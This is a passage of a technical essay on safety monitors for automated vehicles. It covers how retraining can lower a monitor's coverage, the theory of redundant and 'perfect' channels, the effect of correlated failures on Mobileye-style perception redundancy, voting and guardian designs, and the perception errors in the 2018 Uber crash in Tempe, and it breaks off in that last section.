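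Retraining the driver makes the car safer only if it cuts the driver's failure rate by a larger factor than it raises the share of failures the monitor misses. In default traffic, the driver's crash rate fell by a factor of 1.72, while the share the monitor missed rose from 24% to 43%, a factor of 1.79. For the car to become safer, the monitor would have had to catch more than about 59% of failures (1 − 0.24 × 0.50 ÷ 0.29).

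The paper gives no margins of error. If nearly every trip ended in a crash, which is plausible for a car that drives so badly, each coverage figure comes from almost 600 crashes and is uncertain by about 4 percentage points. The fall from 76% to 57% is much larger than this uncertainty. The 4% rise in the car's crash rate in default traffic could easily be due to chance, but the average rise of 13% over all four levels is harder to attribute to chance.

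### Easy and hard hazards

Coverage falls when training mainly removes the failures that the monitor would have caught. Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type, so this example uses invented numbers that reproduce the totals for default traffic. It assumes that the monitor catches 90% of easy hazards, such as a stationary car ahead, and 20% of hard ones, such as a vehicle crossing suddenly from the side. All hazard and crash counts are per 1,000 kilometres.

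| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 76% | 120 |
| Stage 5 if training removes only easy hazards | 190 | 100 | 290 | 66% | 99 |
| Stage 5 as measured | 153 | 137 | 290 | 57% | 125 |

In the second row, coverage drops by 10 percentage points but the car still becomes safer, because the driver causes fewer easy hazards and no more hard ones. Removing easy hazards can lower coverage, but the car crashes more often only if the driver also causes more crashes that the monitor does not prevent. In the third row, hard hazards rise from 100 to 137.

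Such an increase is plausible in a neural network, because training adjusts many parameters at once and can improve its response to stationary cars while worsening its response to crossing traffic. The test itself may also have contributed, because each trip ended at the first crash. The stage 5 driver travelled about 3.4 kilometres before crashing and the stage 2 driver only 2, so the stage 5 driver reached situations that the stage 2 driver rarely met.

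Terrosi and colleagues suggest studying what happens if developers use the monitor's alarms to train the driver, which seems a natural way to make the driver safer. This training might reduce the monitor's coverage even faster, because every correct alarm marks a failure that the monitor can already detect.

### What happens to a fixed failure budget

A team that measured coverage at stage 2 and applied it to the stage 5 driver would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The measured rate was 0.174, 63% higher. A budget that assigns the monitor a fixed coverage, as in the stop-sign example, is therefore valid only for the version of the learned function used to measure that coverage.

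This is a practical problem because manufacturers collect data from their vehicles and retrain their networks repeatedly. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that manufacturers must assess the network and monitor together after every change, which takes much more work than testing each new network alone and keeping the old figure for the monitor.

Without a new measurement, only a weak version of the claim is justified. If the monitor's interventions never do harm, the car cannot crash more often than the driver would alone, so the crash rate at stage 5 is at most 0.42. That bound would hold even if the monitor prevented no crashes.

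According to Popov and Strigini, the only kind of improvement that cannot make the pair worse is one that fixes some of the old version's failures and adds no new ones. Developers can check this on recorded scenarios, though not on everything the car will meet later. Even a partial check is useful because it reveals new failures, and they can test the monitor on those first. If the monitor misses many of them, they can revise it before releasing the new driver.

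### Limits of the experiment

Even at stage 5, the driver crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic, far too often for a real road. Terrosi and colleagues chose an immature driver to get enough crashes to count, and they do not expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. A mature driver might improve more slowly and lose fewer of its easy failures with each update, but most of its remaining failures may already be hard ones. The experiment provides no evidence for either possibility.

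It also covers only one simple monitor and one series of training stages. As a next step, the researchers recommend repeating the training from different starting points to see how often coverage falls. They present their result as proof that the effect can occur and do not claim that it is common.

False alarms could not cause crashes in the test, because the brake was disconnected until the last 2 seconds. The monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps. At 10 steps per second, a rate of 0.6% means one false alarm every 17 seconds on average, although alarms probably come in clusters. A car that braked each time would hardly be usable and might be hit from behind. A driver could also learn bold manoeuvres that are safe to complete but dangerous to interrupt with an emergency stop, so better driving skills could lead to more dangerous interventions.

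The size of the effect also differed in earlier results, which Terrosi and colleagues presented at a workshop in February 2021. Coverage was 82% at stage 2 and 74% at stage 5, so the uncaught share rose from 18% to 26%. The car would still have become safer if the driver's own crash rate had fallen by more than 31%.

### Coverage as a property of the pair

Popov and Strigini had described the possibility twelve years before the experiment. In their model, chance plays no part in whether a given checker detects a given error. For each input and each wrong output, the checker either raises an alarm or does not. In simplified notation,

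coverage = Σ w(x, y) × a(x, y)

The sum runs over all wrong outputs. The weight w(x, y) is the share of the component's failures in which it returns y for the input x, and a(x, y) is 1 if the checker detects that error and 0 if it does not. The checker determines the values of a, but the weights depend on the component and the inputs it receives. Changing the component changes the weights, so coverage can change even if the checker stays the same.

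Their example is a program that calculates the sine of numbers between 0 and 2. A simple checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1 or clearly greater than the input, since neither can be correct. It would detect a result of 1.3, but it would miss a result of 0.5 for an input of 1.5, whose sine is almost 1. Suppose a programmer corrects a fault that produced values above 1 and accidentally introduces a rarer one whose wrong results, like that 0.5, pass both checks. The program now fails less often, but the checker's coverage has dropped to zero.

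The lidar brake has the same kind of gaps, because it detects only driving errors that bring the car too close to an object ahead. Some tasks can be checked completely. If a calculation is reversible, for example, the checker can apply the inverse function to the result and compare the output with the original input, but this doesn't work for driving, which has no inverse.

Popov and Strigini also warn against the common shortcut of measuring coverage separately for each type of situation and averaging the figures by how often each type occurs. Suppose a car spends half its time in the city, where its driver fails in 1% of encounters and the monitor catches 50% of the failures. It spends the other half on country roads, where the driver fails in 0.1% of encounters and the monitor catches 90% of the failures. The average failure rate is 0.55% and the average coverage is 70%, which gives a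 residual failure rate of 0.165%. The correct figure is higher, at 0.255%, because most failures happen in the city, where the monitor catches a smaller share of them.

The general formula contains a correction for this:

residual failure rate = average failure rate × (1 − average coverage) − covariance

The covariance measures whether the monitor does better or worse in situations where the driver fails more often. In the example it is −0.09%, which accounts for the difference. If the monitor did better in the city than in the country, the covariance would be positive and the shortcut would overstate the danger. Testers who know only the two averages cannot tell whether the covariance is positive or negative.

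The same problem affects systems that run two or more complete versions of a program for the same task. Engineers have long known that they cannot simply multiply the failure rates of such versions, but they tend to trust checkers with less scrutiny. Popov and Strigini argue that a checker may be cheaper or more effective than a second version but is no easier to assess. They also doubt that artificial faults can reliably identify the best of several protected products, because each has its own real faults.

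### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a case in which engineers may multiply two probabilities after all. The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either a primary system with about 100,000 lines of software or a much simpler, hardwired secondary system can shut down the reactor. The primary system was allowed to fail in at most 1 of 1,000 demands (situations that call for a shutdown). Its software was too complex for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, but the secondary system was simple enough to make that claim credible.

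Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Engineers cannot be certain that a channel is perfect, so they give a probability that it is imperfect. One way to interpret this probability is as the share of programs that would contain a critical fault, among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same task with the same methods.

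Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument has three steps.

1. If B is perfect, it acts on every demand. The pair can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does.
3. Whether B is perfect does not depend on the present demand, so learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on it.

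The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

The third step would not work with two ordinary failure probabilities. When one channel fails, the demand is more likely to be a difficult one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Two channels that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands will usually fail together on more than one in a million.

The result also offers a way to avoid the retraining problem. A monitor with 99.9% coverage of the failures of one version of the driver may have lower coverage for the next. But a perfect monitor catches all critical failures of any driver, so a probability of 0.001 that the monitor is imperfect applies to every version. After retraining, the developers would need a new value only for p_A.

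Perfection is a strong claim, however, and a single failure in the final tests refutes it. The evidence has to come mainly from analysis, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Both channels can also share an error, for example if their designers misunderstood the same requirement. In their 2009 technical report of the same title, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes:

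probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

With C at 10⁻⁵ and the other two at 10⁻³, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Almost all of it comes from C, so improving either channel would reduce it only slightly.

For a monitor that checks a continuously operating component, they replace p_A with a failure rate and C with the rate of failures that both parts share, such as through a common sensor. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect then greatly reduces the danger from missed failures. False alarms can require a much lower probability of imperfection, because the monitor can raise one at any time, even when the other component is working. If a false alarm would be dangerous, they suggest that this probability may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Tests showing that false alarms are rare would relax this requirement.

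In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is too small to matter in practice.

### A perfect program that checks the wrong thing

The lidar brake in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment does not prevent every crash. If each missed crash counts as a failure of the monitor, then p_B is 1 and the bound is just the driver's own crash rate. The brake's designers could object that its program may be flawless, because it is supposed to brake when an object ahead is too close, and that condition may not be met in time to prevent some crashes.

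Littlewood and Rushby discuss this distinction using a 1997 accident in which an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling faster than that, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as specified, but the condition it checked was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect.

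A monitor can also check something too narrow. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was sending correct commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault kept them from arriving. A monitor that compared the commands with the computer's specification would have found nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby recommend checking conditions taken directly from the safety case, such as a minimum fuel level in the tanks that supply the engines.

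They see no credible way to estimate the probability that such a condition is perfect, so engineers should instead measure how reliably it indicates danger. But for a car, that reliability depends on which dangerous situations the driver creates. After retraining, the measured share of crashes that the braking program prevents is therefore no longer valid, even though a proof that the program is correct still holds.

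The problem disappears if the monitor checks directly for the danger. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. It does not matter why the learned controller flew towards the boundary, so a new version of the controller creates no new kind of failure for this guard, provided the drone's speed and manoeuvres stay within the limits the guard was designed for.

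### Trusting the guard or the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby would extend this approach to learned systems in general. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside with guards, their word for monitors that can intervene. The alternative is to make the learned component itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and restrictions. They think this is inherently difficult and usually provides little credible evidence of safety, though they accept in their longer report that both approaches have merit and that real systems will combine them.

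Their main argument is that effort spent on analysing the guard yields more than the same effort spent on the network. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. If they were already 95% confident that it had no faults, the same test would justify expecting about 10,000 further hours without a failure. Such prior confidence comes from understanding the design in detail, which is possible for a short conventional program but not for a network with millions of parameters.

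A guard needs its own accurate view of the world, which is hard to provide. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this view into two parts. One describes how things behave, such as how far a car travels while braking, and people can write it down and verify it. The other describes what is currently around the car. If the guard takes this second part from the learned perception function, it will approve a manoeuvre into a lane that the function wrongly reports as empty, even if its rules are correct.

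A guard with a simple radar or lidar avoids this dependence but detects much less. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby think strong evidence for automatic emergency braking is feasible within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. They also note that such a brake can react to harmless objects, brakes hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough, and does nothing about other dangers. Their longer report cites tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems had some success against rear-end collisions and none against collisions from the side at intersections.

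They also mention a counterargument. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so a monitor might need to recognise only that a collision is imminent, not how it came about. Terrosi and colleagues' results count against relying on this for a simple brake. Their monitor used such a general rule, but the cause of the danger still mattered because it affected whether the car could stop in time.

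Better perception would let a guard act earlier and more gently, but it normally requires machine learning, and the guard would no longer have the simplicity that was the reason for trusting it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest placing a learned safety layer between the driver and the emergency brake. If the driver misclassifies a dangerous obstacle as a cardboard box and is about to drive over it, the middle layer might detect only an unidentified object and change lanes as a precaution. Nobody would have to prove that this layer is reliable, because its purpose is to reduce how often the car needs the brake.

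The middle layer would also change which situations reach the brake. If it handles most slow-developing dangers, those left for the brake will mainly be sudden ones, for which its coverage is probably lowest. Retraining may have had the same effect on the simulated car. A coverage figure measured without the middle layer would then be too high, so engineers would have to retest the brake with the layer in place and after each update to the layer.

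## Two perception channels that check each other

The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend are simpler than the driver they check. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, instead pairs two complete perception channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this design with sensor fusion, the common practice of combining all sensors into a single model of the surroundings. Each channel builds its own model and has to detect everything that matters for driving. Mobileye developed the channels with separate test fleets, each using only that channel's sensors. According to *True Redundancy*, the finished car relies mainly on the camera channel, and the radar-lidar channel makes failures much rarer.

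### Which errors count

Mobileye measures safety by mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next. This figure depends on what counts as a failure. Mobileye's safety methodology defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, so losing a pedestrian for a single frame usually does not count. The company accounts separately for driving policy, meaning decisions such as when to yield. People can agree on whether there was a car ahead but may disagree on who should have given way.

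This definition is hard to apply to recordings of uneventful drives, because someone has to judge what would have happened. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), of Intel and Mobileye, propose a test that a program can run. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of formulas for the distance a car must keep from other road users. A perception error counts if the car ahead is closer than the required distance but is perceived as beyond it. If the formulas require 60 metres and the true distance is 50, an error that places the car at 70 metres counts, but one that places it at 55 does not, because the system would still react.

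Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of such errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. For traffic recorded on German motorways, they conclude that a mean time between failures of a million hours requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. The multiplication assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. Dense traffic could violate this assumption, since it hides vehicles from the sensors and leaves less room to brake.

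The targets in these documents differ. Oboril and colleagues put the human rate at one severe accident per 100,000 hours and want automated cars to be 10 to 100 times better, which means 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours between collisions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel when it owned Mobileye, sets a goal of 10⁷ hours between sensing failures. Mobileye's later statement, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), requires an MTBF at least as good as human statistics and the elimination of unreasonable risk, but gives no number of hours. The company argues that human statistics alone are too weak a standard because they include drivers who are drunk or texting.

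### The p² argument

If each channel fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability p². Weast applies this to two channels with an MTBF of 10,000 hours each. Each channel has a probability of about 10⁻⁴ of failing in a given hour, so the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. The pair would have an MTBF of 10⁸ hours, ten times the goal. Weast's figure for human drivers is one injury accident caused about every 50,000 hours, so the pair's MTBF would be 2,000 times as long, although the paper states a factor of 10,000.

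If the argument holds, using two channels greatly reduces the testing required. By the rule of three, demonstrating an MTBF of 10⁷ hours with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving 8 hours a day would need about a century. Demonstrating 10⁴ hours takes only 30,000 hours per channel, and the same fleet could test both channels in two and a half months. The reduction applies again to every software update that requires a new test. Mobileye likewise claimed in a 2020 article that separate channels reduce validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

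The hour is an arbitrary unit, however. If Weast had calculated by the minute, the same two channels would have an MTBF of 6 billion hours, because both failures would have to occur in the same minute. Counting by the hour is therefore cautious if failures occur at random times. But a perception channel usually fails because of something in the scene, and both channels process the same scene at the same moment. The safety of the pair depends on whether one channel detects the objects that the other misses.

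### What a small correlation does

Without the assumption of independence, the formula needs a second term:

probability of joint failure = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the channels tend to fail on the same occasions. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express it through the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the channels always fail together. For two channels with the same small failure probability p, the formula becomes

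probability of joint failure ≈ p² + ρ × p

If p is 10⁻⁴ and ρ is only 0.01, the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is 10⁻⁶, so the channels fail together about 100 times as often as they would if they were independent. Weast's pair would then have an MTBF of about 1 million hours instead of 100 million, short of the goal of 10 million.

When one channel fails, the probability that the other fails too is about ρ + p. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that each channel catches about 99% of the other's failures. Reaching 10⁷ hours with these channels requires 99.9% coverage, and the full benefit of independence requires 99.99%.

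Measuring this coverage is difficult for the same reason as testing a monitor separately from its detector, which is that failures are rare. To establish 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, developers need about 3,000 failures of one channel, all caught by the other. Collecting them takes 30 million hours, as long as the direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the statistics of correlation coefficients.

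Mobileye's separate fleets cannot provide this evidence, however far they drive, because a car with only cameras does not record what a lidar would have detected. The company also validates its perception software on billions of miles of data from customers' driver-assistance systems. These data may include many camera failures, but they could show joint failures only if the same cars also carried the second channel.

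Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled images are needed to test a perception system. They base their safety standard on fatal accidents in Germany and require the system to be much safer than a human driver. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test takes 1.5 trillion images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between the channels raises it to 37 billion. At their lowest labelling cost of about €0.78 per image, the test would cost €40 million with independent channels and €29 billion with correlated ones.

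### Failures shared by independent programmers

Software engineers had a similar dispute in the 1980s about running several versions of a program and taking a vote. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

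Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers from different universities still made some of the same errors. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed in all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none. The published counts imply a correlation of 0.59 for this pair. Other pairs never failed together, so the average over all programs is a poor guide to any particular pair.

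Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these values. Most of the students had little professional experience, so the result might not apply fully to experienced programmers. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

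Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application. Their programs all received the same input, whereas a camera and a lidar measure different things, so the experiment is closer to two networks that share a camera than to Mobileye's two channels. It still shows that separate development is not enough to make failures independent.

### Correlations between neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the same effect in pairs of small image classifiers. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for small photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 and 0.66. Using a different network design made hardly any difference.

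They also tried to train networks to make different errors. Strong pressure to differ lowered the correlation below 0.3, but it also reduced average accuracy on letters from 91% to 72%. Milder pressure slightly improved the pair's joint answer, though the training did not produce two networks that were both accurate and independent.

Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation more. In another experiment, five networks viewed the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, and the average correlation was about 0.24. At a small failure rate, two channels with that correlation would fail together about a quarter as often as a single channel fails. The digits were a different and smaller collection than the letters, so the change of viewpoint may not explain the whole reduction. All these networks also erred on at least 9% of the images, and the correlation could be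 quite different for channels that fail once in 10,000 hours.

Published measurements of the correlation between camera and lidar detectors on real roads are hard to find. Berk (2018) described how to estimate sensors' error rates by comparing redundant sensors, without separate ground-truth data, but left the dependence between different sensor technologies for future work. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

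There are good physical reasons to expect a lower correlation for such different sensors. Low sun can blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes ways this advantage can disappear. Software may freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. Bad weather may also coincide with a worn or slightly displaced sensor, producing false or misplaced objects that look like ordinary clutter.

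Mobileye's design can be valuable even if the channels' failures are not independent. With a correlation of 0.01, joint failures would still be 100 times rarer than failures of one channel. But Mobileye has not supported its claim that testing each channel separately proves how safe the pair is.

### The price of braking when either channel sees an obstacle

Multiplying the two miss probabilities also assumes that the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle. If both had to agree, the car would not brake for a pedestrian that only one channel detected. But a car that brakes on either report also brakes for each channel's false alarms.

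The following table compares the possible rules for an invented example. Each channel misses 1 in 1,000 hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 harmless scenes, and all errors are independent.

| The car brakes if | Hazards missed per million | False alarms per million harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| its only channel reports an obstacle | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| either of two channels reports one | 1 | 1,999 |
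| both of two channels report one | 1,999 | 1 |
| any of three channels reports one | 0.001 | 2,997 |
| at least two of three channels report one | 3 | 3 |

Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025) reports that Mobileye itself raises the same objection, that unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely if any of three sensors can trigger the brakes.

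Researchers disagree about how much this matters for safety. Weast considers false alarms uncomfortable but harmless as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Oboril and colleagues partly support this view for motorways. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm can cause a severe collision only if the following car is less than 20 metres behind, a gap of about half a second. But some drivers follow that closely, and a longer false alarm endangers cars farther back. The developers of SMIRK, by contrast, treated braking for no reason as potentially fatal.

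Channels with different sensors also disagree about many things that do not matter. A lidar may detect a bush that the camera network has no category for. According to *The Safety Shell* (2023), such differences can often trigger the fallback and stop the car in designs that compare unlike perception systems. Making the channels more different may therefore reduce joint misses but increase unnecessary stops.

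### Voting among three channels

A vote in which two of three channels must agree reduces both kinds of error, because a single channel can neither stop the car nor prevent it from stopping. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, works through an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. After an allowance for the small sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian:

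P(failure) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* estimates that supporting the same figure by testing the whole voting system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many. The calculation assumes independence as a first step, and the framework includes a later step for dependent performance.

That later step could change the answer substantially. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three sensors, perhaps because of heavy spray. These pedestrians alone would raise the failure probability to about 10 times the calculated value. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have about a 90% chance of including none of them, so the developers would probably not notice the problem.

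Voting also reduces protection against misses. In thick fog, a camera and a lidar may both miss a pedestrian whom the radar still detects, and the vote would then reject the radar's detection. For the channels in the table, a correlation of 0.01 between the misses of each pair would raise the number of missed hazards from 3 per million to between 11 and 33 per million, depending on how often all three channels miss the same hazard.

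### Primary, guardian and fallback

A vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake. It is not defined for a question such as where the lane runs, because three systems will usually give three slightly different answers. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, present a rule for such cases:

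- The primary system predicts the position of the lane.
- The guardian checks whether this prediction is valid.
- The fallback system makes its own prediction.

If the guardian accepts the primary's answer, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's answer without a further check. The guardian is therefore a monitor of the primary system.

The car gets a wrong answer in three cases. The primary may be wrong and the guardian accept it. The primary may be wrong and the guardian correctly reject it, but the fallback is wrong as well. Or the primary may be right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong. Each case takes at least two errors. If p, g and f are the error probabilities of the primary, guardian and fallback, and the errors are independent, the three cases add up to

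P(wrong answer) = pg + pf + gf − 2pgf

This is the same formula as for the vote. If each component errs once in 1,000 times, the car gets a wrong answer about 3 times in a million. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state as a theorem that if each probability is at most ε, the combined error is of the order of ε².

The first product, pg, corresponds to the usual residual failure rate. The other two describe failures of the fallback, which the simpler calculation assumes always works. They also include the harm from false alarms, since rejecting a good answer exposes the car to the fallback's errors.

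Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state the independence condition openly, but the slides give no evidence that real components satisfy it. The guardian's average error rate is not enough to check it. Suppose the guardian errs once in 1,000 cases overall but accepts 1% of the primary's wrong answers. The first product then rises from 1 in a million to 10 in a million, more than three times the total under independence. Like the lidar brake in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, the guardian would also need retesting whenever the primary system changed.

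In the slides, Mobileye also argues against training one large network on all sensors at once. In an invented mathematical example, two sensors are easy to learn from and a third is hard, and each gives a wrong signal with probability ε. Networks trained separately and combined by a vote have an error on the order of ε². A single network learns to rely on the easy sensors, and its error stays at ε for a very long time. The example illustrates a real risk in training, but it assumes that the three sensors are independent, so it cannot show that a vote would work as well on the road. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since the slides contrast its design with Tesla's.

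### Tests of the Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage*, a design from Clausthal University of Technology, applies a majority rule to the object lists produced by several learned detectors. A monitor compares the type, distance and size of the objects, but only within a safety zone calculated from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. This restriction addresses the problem described in *The Safety Shell*. The system uses an object in the zone only if a majority of the detectors confirm it. If the lists differ too much, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system can exclude the deviating detector.

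Another monitor compares the camera image with the training data. If it finds something unfamiliar, the system is supposed to switch from the learned detectors to a conventional program that groups lidar points into simple shapes, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. This program needs no training data, but it uses the same lidar as the learned lidar detector, so a faulty lidar could disable both.

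The researchers tested the two monitors in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. They used only two learned detectors, one for the camera and one for the lidar, so a majority required both to agree. In one test, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera detector classified the box as a truck, while the lidar detector did not classify it as a vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

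Stopping was sensible whichever detector was right, because there was a box on the road. In this two-channel version, any disagreement about an object in the zone can stop the car, so the test resembled the rule of braking when either channel detects an obstacle, which has a higher rate of false alarms. If both detectors had missed the box, their lists would have agreed and this monitor would not have raised an alarm.

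In the other test, a person lay on the road. The camera monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and stopped the car, and the system saved the images. After the researchers retrained the perception model on these images, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. The second run repeated the staged scene that had supplied the new training data, so it did not show whether the model would recognise another person in a different position.

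The tests were qualitative, and the researchers examined each monitor separately. The results include no figures for coverage, false-alarm rate or correlation between the detectors. The researchers had not yet tested the switch to the conventional program, and planned to do so on public roads. The experiment is a useful first step because it shows that the monitors can stop a real car in two prepared situations, but it gives little evidence of how often they would succeed.

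### Designs for production cars

Driving Vision News reports that Mobileye intends to use the primary-guardian-fallback method in Chauffeur, a motorway system that lets the driver look away at speeds up to 130 km/h. The report says Chauffeur will launch in 2027, led by Audi. BMW's system, Personal Pilot L3, already has regulatory approval for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The BMW paper explains in detail how to calculate the risk of a redundant system, but it warns that its examples sacrifice some realism, particularly in their numbers, so the miss rates in the voting example are not evidence of how well the car's sensors perform.

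A car driven by a single end-to-end network, such as Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car, may have no list of objects for a second channel to compare with its own. A checker must then assess the planned movement, for instance by testing whether it keeps the distances RSS requires. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that an end-to-end network can reach a sufficient MTBF by itself. Mobileye's perception network has an extra output for driving commands, but they consider this output acceptable only as a redundant component with a low MTBF.

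The Mobileye and BMW documents do not establish whether any car on sale in 2026 pairs an end-to-end driver with a conventional checker. For such a car, the most useful evidence would be the share of the driver's dangerous errors that the checker catches, measured while both process the same traffic and measured again after each update. Separate failure rates for the driver and the checker are not enough to work out how often both fail at once.

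## The 2018 Tempe collision and the emergency brake that was switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Volvo's emergency brake, which had a separate radar and camera, could have served as a second channel, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving.

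The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's public file on the case also contains a more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

### How the software lost track of a moving person

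The car carried a lidar, eight radars and several cameras. Uber's software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class, such as continuing along the lane, and from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.

The software repeatedly changed the woman's class as she walked from the left towards the car's lane. Each time, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. An object classed as "other" also had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

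| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
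| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The radar detected her from about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. A test that counted only missed objects would therefore have recorded no error. But each time the system changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road. When she kept the same class long enough for a new history to form, the software expected her to travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

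Even if the software had correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its designers had not provided for jaywalking. It could have predicted the crossing from her measured velocity, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

A monitor that checked the sequence of outputs could have treated the changing classifications as evidence of an error, but the NTSB describes no rule that slowed the car when the classification kept changing.

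### One second without braking

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 70 km/h and, based on its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact.

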